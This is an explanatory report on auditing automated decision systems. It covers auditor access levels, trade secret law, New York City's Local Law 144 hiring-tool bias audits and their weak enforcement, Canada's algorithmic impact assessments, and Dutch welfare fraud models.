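# Algorithmic impact audits and their limits: trade secrets, privacy and outside access to AI systems

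## What AI audits, impact assessments and explanations are, and why companies limit access

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Auditing is much older in finance, where outside accountants read a company's private books and publish an opinion on them. Banks, employers and public agencies now use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from a benefits inspector, and the people affected can seldom see how. Audits are one way to find out. Others are the impact assessment, which an organisation usually writes before it starts using a system, and the explanation it gives a person about a decision. All of them depend on access to information that the system's owner may prefer to keep private.

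Suppose a bank buys a loan-scoring model from a software vendor. The model, which the vendor trained on 200,000 old loans, turns an application (income, debts, missed payments, postcode) into a score between 0 and 1,000. The bank lends to anyone who scores 600 or more. Applicants learn only whether the bank approved them, not their score.

### Audit, evaluation, impact assessment, explanation

The most basic of these activities is evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies with the most capable AI models, uses the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. An evaluation of the loan model could show how often it gives a high score to people who later default, or that it approves 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women. Verification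 is the narrower task of checking whether one particular claim is true, such as the vendor's assurance that the model ignores postcodes.

An audit can contain both, but it also needs a standard and a judgement on whether that standard was met. Verma, Padh and Thelisson, in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed beforehand. The gap between 60% and 45% becomes an audit finding once the auditor checks it against a discrimination law, or the bank's own lending policy, and reports whether the bank complied, over what period and on what evidence. A weak standard is therefore easy to pass. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a company's claims is worth little if the claims are trivial.

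An algorithmic impact assessment comes earlier than an audit, and the organisation that wants to use the system usually writes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Reisman and colleagues proposed such assessments in 2018, modelling them on environmental assessments and calling for a description of the system and its purpose before deployment. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a version from public bodies and from private companies that score people for credit or insurance. The bank would have to state what the model is for, whom it affects, the specific risks to those people, who oversees it, and what happens if the risks come true. For example, it might write that applicants with short credit histories, many of them recent immigrants, risk unfairly low scores. The bank could write much of this without running the model. *Bureaucratic Silences*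 (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, cautions that how well such assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out.

An explanation concerns one decision and goes to the person it affects, or to whoever rules on that person's complaint. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes it from system documentation, which covers data, design and known limits and is meant for regulators and auditors. For the loan model, the explanation might be a letter saying that the bank declined the application because of two missed payments in the past year and debts equal to 48% of income. A clear letter can still be wrong, for example if it cites missed payments when the real reason was the applicant's postcode. Casper, Ezell and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), cite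 the American standards institute NIST for the requirement that an explanation reflect the actual reason for an output, and they find that techniques working only from inputs and outputs often fail to meet it. Even an accurate letter wouldn't show the applicant how the model treats other people, and an audit that found equal approval rates wouldn't show her why the bank turned her down.

### Who audits, and what they examine

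In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as when the vendor's staff test the vendor's model. In quality management, a second-party audit is a customer's audit of a supplier, so here the bank would examine the vendor. A body independent of both carries out a third-party audit, which many writers call an external audit. Usage is not settled, though. Farley and Lansang, in *AI Auditing* (2025), reserve "third-party" for researchers who examine a system without the company's knowledge or approval, and "external" for firms that the company hires.

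More independent auditors tend to have less access. Internal auditors can question the engineers directly, and the company has little fear for its secrets. But as Farley and Lansang point out, a company auditing itself can choose a standard that its product already meets and publish only the flattering results. Uninvited researchers owe the company nothing, but they have to guess at the data and the design, and the company can close their accounts or invoke its terms of service against them. A hired firm sees more than they do, but its client pays it and decides whether to hire it again.

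Audits also differ in what they examine. An audit of the model covers only the scoring function. An audit of the deployed system covers the whole process from application to loan, including the supplier of credit histories, the cutoff at 600, and the loan officers who can overrule a score. An audit of the organisation examines who approved the model, which tests they relied on, and how complaints were handled. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining a part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model can score men and women alike while the bank's loan officers overrule refusals mostly for men, and an auditor who saw only the model would miss this. Similarly, if the vendor retrains the model every quarter, an audit of the spring version may have little bearing on the autumn one.

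### Kinds of access

Casper and colleagues sort access into four kinds. They took three of the names from software and security testing and coined "outside-the-box" themselves.

| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | A question about the loan model that it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit applications and see the decisions | Does changing only the postcode turn an approval into a refusal? |
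| Grey-box | Some internal values as well, such as the score | Does the postcode move the score even where the decision stays the same? |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal computations, and the ability to retrain it | Which inputs pull scores down, and has the model formed an internal stand-in for ethnicity? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, logs, staff | Why does the postcode matter, and did anyone at the bank know? |

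Black-box testing, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, can reveal a lot. An auditor can submit thousands of invented applications in pairs, alike except for one detail, and count how often the decisions differ. Inputs and outputs may be enough to show whether a system has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes, according to the American telecommunications agency NTIA in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). Casper and colleagues are more doubtful, because a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in its underlying reasoning, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw. A finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists, but cannot rule out failures without further assumptions.

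The two positions are more compatible than they seem. An auditor can tell whether the bank approved fewer women last year from the record of that year's applications and decisions, without knowing what went on inside the model. But the auditor can't get that record by querying the model. Testing it with invented applicants shows how it behaves, but finding out how it treated the people who actually applied requires the bank's logs, which count as outside-the-box access.

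White-box access changes what an auditor can rule out. Suppose the model is a simple scorecard:

score = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × missed payments + w₃ × postcode group

Here b is a starting value and each w is a weight. Anyone who can see the weights can read off w₃ and know how much a postcode affects the score. A neural network spreads the same influence over a great many weights, so the auditor needs tools. One is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input changes, which the auditor can use to search for applications where a trivial edit would reverse the decision. Another is a second, smaller model used to predict a hidden trait from the first model's internal values. Casper and colleagues describe this method for a chatbot that might tailor its answers to its users' politics. The same method could be applied to lending. If the smaller model cannot predict applicants'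 ethnicity from those values, the auditor has stronger evidence that the scorer does not use ethnicity than any batch of test applications could give. A successful prediction would not prove that the scorer uses ethnicity, since a model may contain information that it never uses, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect.

None of this shows where a fault came from. Farley and Lansang imagine an insurer whose AI system quotes higher premiums in certain parts of town. The auditor finds the pattern by submitting test applications, but finds the cause, old data from a time when many young drivers lived there, only by also examining the company's systems and development practices. In the loan example, training data would show whether the vendor's model learned only from people who had been given bank loans, which would leave it with no repayment records for anyone the banks refused.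 NTIA, in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), adds governance information about how a company decides on design, testing and modification. Brundage and colleagues also include board minutes, decision logs and interviews with staff.

Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model itself, so an auditor can hold every document about the loan model and still be unable to run it. Definitions vary slightly, since Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it outside the box. In an intermediate arrangement, called "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. Researchers have tested experimentally how much each kind of access adds. Because the differences can be large, Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose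 what access they had. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to include an assurance level, which states how much confidence its conclusion deserves given what the auditor could check.

### What makes information a trade secret

Companies often resist such access by citing trade secrets. In the United States Code, *§1839. Definitions* (2021) sets the federal test for a trade secret. It covers all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, including programs, formulas and compilations, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

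The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), which member states carry out through their own laws, has three conditions that come to much the same:

- the information is secret, in that people in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it so.

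Under both tests, secrecy depends on what rivals and specialists know, and hardly at all on what the general public knows. Congress made this explicit in 2016, when it replaced the words "the public" in the American definition with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. So a fact that every competing lender knows, such as that missed payments lower a credit score, is not a trade secret even if no loan applicant in the country knows it.

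A rival who had the vendor's exact weights, however, could run the same scorer without paying for the data or the training, and the vendor can keep the weights on its own servers while it sells the scores. *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, on the legal site Mondaq, argues that the weights of leading AI models and the methods of training them "comfortably satisfy" the American test for a trade secret. In a talk summarised by Rutgers in *Prof Hrdy Presents at Philadelphia Intellectual Property Law Association PIPLA* (2025), the law professor Camilla Hrdy extended the reasoning to at least some algorithms, code and training data. Source code records how the vendor cleans and combines its inputs, work that a competitor would otherwise have to repeat. Training data can qualify even when single facts in it are known elsewhere, because the directive protects information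 that is secret "as a body" or in its precise assembly. Each borrower knows his own debts, but nobody outside the vendor has all 200,000 histories in one file.

Trade secret protection requires reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so a vendor that left its model's weights on an open server would not qualify. A model's outputs are also harder to protect than its internal workings. Both laws allow reverse engineering, and the directive treats what someone learns by observing or testing a publicly available product as lawfully acquired, unless that person is under a valid duty not to. An uninvited researcher who probes the bank's public application form and works out that postcodes affect the decision therefore does not steal a trade secret by doing so, though a contract may forbid the probing.

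A company can therefore show a trade secret to an auditor while keeping it from the public. The law requires reasonable measures to protect the secret, and sharing it under a duty of confidence does not end that protection. American courts count confidentiality agreements and need-to-know limits as evidence that the owner took proper care, as Chambers notes in *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). If the auditor leaks the weights in breach of that duty, the disclosure is unlawful under both American law and the directive. The directive also leaves intact any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. Its preamble treats disclosure in a statutory audit as lawful, though the recipient remains bound by the duty of confidentiality.

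On the law alone, then, trade secrecy is a reason to set terms for an auditor but a poor reason to refuse one access. Companies can object that no court can make a leaked secret secret again, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the worry that an auditor serving several competitors will carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. A less noticed problem is that the agreement that lets an auditor see the loan model can also forbid the auditor to publish the evidence, so the public must take the conclusion on trust.

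### Three grounds for refusing access

Companies' and agencies' reasons for refusing auditors access include commercial secrecy, privacy and security. Commercial secrecy protects the vendor's lead over its competitors. Privacy protects the people in the data, in this case past borrowers and everyone who has applied since. Security protects the system and the people who depend on it from theft, tampering and misuse.

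Companies often cite these grounds together when they refuse access, and NTIA itself classes trade secrets under security, but each ground calls for a different answer. A vendor can agree by contract to give up its own commercial secrecy, but it cannot waive the privacy of 200,000 borrowers, who are exposed as soon as an auditor reads their files, even if the auditor reveals nothing. Privacy also obstructs audits meant to protect people, because testing whether the model disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing which applicants belong to it. NTIA uses loan applicants as its example of this problem and suggests collecting less data and obscuring the sensitive parts before storing them. A confidentiality agreement is not enough for security either, since it binds the auditor but not a thief who breaks into the auditor's laptop or a fraudster who learns which answers raise a score above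 600. Casper and colleagues therefore favour arrangements in which the model stays on the developer's servers and auditors work through a controlled interface or on the premises.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company still refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

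## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial decision software, specifically the programs that employers use to sort job applicants. The law largely avoids disputes over access because the audit only compares the rates at which applicants of each sex and race got through, which requires hiring records but nothing from inside the software. But researchers who looked for published audits found few, and they usually couldn't tell whether an employer without one was breaking the law or had nothing to audit.

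### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules.

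The law covers hiring software only if it makes a prediction or sorts people into classes, and if a computer chose at least some of the inputs and their weights. The employer must also rely on the score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that gives a résumé score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each is therefore covered, but one that gives the score and an interview half the weight each is not. The law applies to early screening as well as the final choice. DCWP explains in its official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply is not covered, because those people have not yet applied.

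The auditor must be able to judge impartially and must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or hold a financial interest in either. DCWP does not license or approve auditors. A vendor may arrange the audit of its own product, but the employer is still responsible for having it done.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, on the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. Alongside the summary, the employer must post the date it began using the tool.

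At least ten business days before using such a tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. Candidates can also find out what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the rules do not require the employer to provide one. Candidates do not learn their own scores or why they were rejected.

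The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of it could cost an employer at most about $547,500.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

For a tool that picks people to move forward, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = people selected from the group ÷ people in the group who applied

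impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 60 of 500 from group B. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, and group B's impact ratio is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60. If the tool treated the two groups alike, chance would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a thousand.

The same calculation is much less informative when there are fewer applicants. If the tool selects 20 of 100 people from group A and 15 of 100 from group B, the ratio is 0.75, which also looks poor. But chance alone would produce a gap of at least five people, in either direction, more than a third of the time. One more selection from group B would raise the ratio to 0.80.

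Some tools only score candidates and leave the choice to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's. This works well only if the employer sets its own cutoff near the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate while the published ratio is still 1.00.

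The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, which in the city's example of a résumé screener gives two, seven and fourteen ratios respectively. Only one of the 23 is below 0.8. It is the ratio of 0.789 for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Because numbers this small are unreliable, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary still gives the group's size and rate. As a result, small groups, which often have the most reason to worry, may get no ratio.

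### The four-fifths rule

The figure of 0.8 comes from federal guidelines on employee selection. Under their four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look further, but the two examples above show why the rule can't determine whether a practice has an adverse impact. An employer with thousands of applicants could have a ratio of 0.85 that chance cannot explain, while a small employer could have a ratio of 0.75 by chance.

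Local Law 144 adopts the calculation but not the threshold. DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the result, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without violating the law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Publishing the audit results was meant to help job seekers avoid employers with bad results and to make employers want better software, partly for fear of discrimination claims. But a rejected applicant's lawyer can use a published low ratio as evidence, which gives the employer a good reason not to publish it. Fear of being sued is probably a stronger motive for secrecy here than commerce, privacy or security.

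### The search for published audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audits. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask about any documents they had missed. They ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

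The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have decided that their use of it fell outside the law's definition. Others may have sent their notices by email, or put the audit somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them.

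Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit, as Consumer Reports points out in *New Research*, and outsiders can't check the facts behind that decision. Two companies can run the same software on the same kind of applicant, but only the one whose managers give the score more weight than any other factor needs an audit. Applicants can't find out how much weight the managers gave it.

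The published results also looked suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, nine were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but they found one employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not answer when asked why.

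### What the published audits contained

For a later, larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, because the city kept no public register and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report may cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published any. More than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

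In this collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine in 386 because the two studies counted different things. A full audit contains about two dozen ratios, many for small groups, so it can include a low one even when nearly all the others are high. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

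A more worrying problem is that many of the figures had little to do with the employer that posted them. The rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if the jobs are not similar. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. For example, one company might select 40 of 200 applicants from group A and 20 of 200 from group B, a ratio of 0.50. If other companies using the tool select 360 of 1,800 from each group, the pooled rates are 20% and 19%, and the first company can post a ratio of 0.95.

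Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue included many identical results, probably because they drew on the same analyses. The researchers could not establish the cause. One possibility is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which would be lawful.

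Another 16% of reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. DCWP sets no standard for such data. One auditor filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another report used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate, so neither could show how the software treated applicants.

The market for audits was small, with 11 auditing firms. Three of them produced 56% of the reports: Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group with 20% each, and BABL AI with 16%. The reports varied widely, although a few experienced firms could in principle make audits more consistent. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires. In 54%, they found an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rules specify. One firm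 announced whether each tool had "passed", even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that firm with a failing verdict.

### Missing demographic data

Auditors need to know applicants' race or sex to compare groups, but applicants often don't disclose it. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, this information was missing for some applicants. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered those the auditor could count.

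The law requires the summary to give the number of missing people but lets the auditor calculate the ratios without them. To see how much this could matter, the researchers asked what would happen if all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If x is the number missing, that group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

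The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected every missing person, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. For example, if a tool selects 200 of 1,000 people from group A and 90 of 500 from group B, the rates are 20% and 18%, and the reported ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.90. Suppose that another 250 people were left out because their race was unknown. If they all belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, group B's rate would be 90 ÷ 750, or 12%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 45% and the ratio about 2.27.

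When Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lower limit this way for the published audits, it fell below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. These figures show how often a reassuring ratio depends on people the auditor left out, not how many tools discriminate.

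An employer could easily narrow the range by publishing how many of the unidentified applicants its tool selected. It already has that number, which would rule out the most extreme cases. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing it, but the law doesn't require it. The auditor can't estimate the missing data, because DCWP bars inferred demographic data from these audits, including race estimated from a name and address. The ban avoids labelling people wrongly, but it leaves the auditor dependent on what applicants choose to disclose. An employer that collects no demographic data can use test data instead.

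### What the calculation leaves out

Even with complete data, an impact ratio would not show whether the software is good at choosing employees. A program that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 for every large group. A low ratio might come from a test of a skill the job needs or from an arbitrary barrier, and the calculation can't distinguish them. The ratio does not measure validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

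The audits also leave out age and disability. A lawsuit alleges that AI tools from Workday, a dominant supplier of personnel software, discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants, as The Spokesman-Review reported in *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026). An audit under Local Law 144 could help test the claim about race if the auditor had the right records. It would not reveal discrimination by age or disability, even if every applicant over 50 had been rejected. Disability would be hard to add because disabilities vary so much that a single selection rate for all disabled people could hide a tool that fails people with a speech impairment, for example.

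Finding the cause of a bad ratio requires more access than calculating the ratio. The vendor usually keeps the model and its training data, and the law does not require the vendor to show them to the employer or the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports seldom stated what access the auditor had. They suggest that lawmakers consider requiring "de facto" white-box access in future laws. This would raise questions about the vendor's commercial secrecy that the present law has mostly avoided.

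There is still a reasonable case for the law. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* stresses that it makes employers account for how their systems treat actual job seekers. An outsider who submits invented résumés can't learn this. A count of real outcomes is also cheap and easy to check, and it exposes no source code. Before 2023 there was no comparable public collection of results.

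The law may also have changed employers' behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described other employers pulling back in a similar way, despite the lack of enforcement. It is unknown whether this helped applicants, because the human recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased than it was, and nobody has to publish the same figures for them.

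The better criticism is that the law is weakest for the employers whose audits matter most. The published figures come mainly from employers willing to disclose them, and an employer whose impact ratio suggests bias risks more by complying than by staying silent, at least while the city isn't checking.

### Enforcement

The city did little to check compliance in the first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had relied mainly on complaints and received very few.

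The small number of complaints is weak evidence of whether employers were obeying the law. Few applicants can know that a program rejected them, let alone that the program needed an audit. Those who did complain might not have got through, because 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's general helpline, never reached DCWP, DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which is one of the three largest auditors under the law and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

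DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP's investigators had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, so the potential violations were among employers that had made some visible effort to comply. The Comptroller's staff could not tell from this sample how many other employers were required to have an audit but had published nothing.

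DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better records and more technical help in reviewing audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

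Wright and colleagues read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. The law's text partly supports the Comptroller, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over any violation without waiting for a complaint. But it creates no special right to inspect an employer's software.

DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, along with more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools in its November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The rules themselves will probably stay the same for now. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027,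 lists planned rules on subjects including junk fees and horse-drawn cabs, but none on hiring software. The city council has ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

Federal pressure, which was supposed to give the published ratios some force, has weakened. Burrows describes a Trump administration campaign against disparate impact law, which lets people challenge a practice for its unequal effects without proving intent. Some states are moving the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice of its use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In New York City, by contrast, an employer can comply with Local Law 144 by measuring the disparity in how its software treats people and posting the number.

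## Government impact assessments in Canada and welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

New York's bias audits measure how hiring software has already treated applicants, whereas Canadian federal departments must fill in a questionnaire assessing an automated system before they use it. Dutch cities write similar assessments. Journalists also obtained the models that Rotterdam and Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud, which makes it possible to compare what officials wrote about a system with how it scored people.

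### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts an automated decision system into production. The requirement covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines as one that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. A program that sorts benefit claims for an officer therefore needs an assessment even if the officer makes every final decision.

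The current form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The points for the risk answers add up to a raw impact score, which can reach 169. Nearly two-thirds of those points come from questions about the data, such as whether it includes personal information, and about the effects on people, such as how long they last and whether they can be reversed. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points and cover consultation, data quality checks, privacy safeguards, audit trails and a way to appeal.

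Mitigation changes the result only if it reaches 80% of the maximum:

current score = raw impact score, if the mitigation score is below 0.8 × 77

current score = 0.85 × raw impact score, if the mitigation score is 0.8 × 77 or more

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% and above.

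Suppose that a department plans a program for home repair grants, which will approve simple applications and send the rest to an officer. Its answers might produce these scores:

| Risk area | Maximum | Grant program |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 32 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 90 |

A score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, just over the 80% mark, it deducts 15% and ends up with 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. With 61 points, it would deduct nothing and stay in Level III, just as it would with 20.

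At every level, the department must consult its lawyers before development starts, test the system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions. Levels II, III and IV also require peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the rules on the type of review and on human involvement in decisions become stricter as the level rises. Level I requirements are much lighter. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work give it a raw score of 30, place it in Level I, and list "None" under peer review, notice to the people affected, and analysis of the effects on different groups.

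A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This denies it credit for safeguards it can't confirm, but it also treats unknown risks as low. If the grant program came from a vendor, and the department couldn't answer data questions worth six points, the program's raw score would fall from 90 to 84. That is just under 50%, so the program would be rated Level II without any mitigation. Departments are quite likely to have such gaps in their knowledge of bought software. The same guidance tells them to consider whether licences and trade secrets will limit their ability to examine and test it.

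Departments must be ready to supply evidence for their answers on request, but the score is based on what they report about themselves. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes the same reliance on self-assessment in tools from Dubai's government and a Ghanaian university. The consultation draft of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed periodic review, explanation, peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges.

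Finished assessments appear on the Open Government Portal. They include assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and of the ArriveCAN travel app's feature for recognising proof of vaccination. The Secretariat's guidance does not give the number of published assessments or the number of systems that need one, so readers cannot tell from it how many are missing.

### Missing assessments in Dutch cities

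European data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment whenever the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The assessment must cover the purpose and legal basis of the processing, whether it is necessary and proportionate, and what could go wrong. Bagchi (2025) asked the ten largest Dutch cities for their assessments of algorithms used to profile people or look for fraud, for *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, written for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom.

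Only Amsterdam, Groningen, Nijmegen and Utrecht supplied documents in time for the study, and these covered 11 algorithms. Almere and Eindhoven replied that they used no such algorithms. Tilburg had no assessments, although it lists 13 algorithms in the national register. The Hague and Breda had sent nothing after more than six months. Rotterdam ignored the request and a formal warning, then published some documents without comment seven months after the request.

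Several of the existing assessments lacked detail. They often did not make clear whether anyone had consulted the city's data protection officer or what the officer had advised. In an assessment of a project on property enforcement, Utrecht blacked out the legal basis on which the police processed criminal records. Officials working on an Amsterdam project to find residents in poverty wrote that they were still looking for a legal basis and were ahead of the legislature.

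The register doesn't fill the gap, because cities join it voluntarily. Breda had registered nothing, even though journalists had found that it searched for fraud in poor neighbourhoods without a legal basis and against the advice of its own data protection officer.

### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city built it with the consultancy Accenture. The model turned 315 pieces of information about a person into a score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some had to hand over bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors could lead to reduced benefits or large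 demands for repayment.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation working with the magazine WIRED, spent almost two years obtaining the material. Its reporters made more than 100 public records requests across a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them a model they could examine in detail. The city first released the source code, a list of the variables and their importance, performance evaluations, and a handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022 it agreed to release the trained model itself, a file that returns a score for any set of 315 entries. The reporters then had white-box access and many of the documents an auditor would want.

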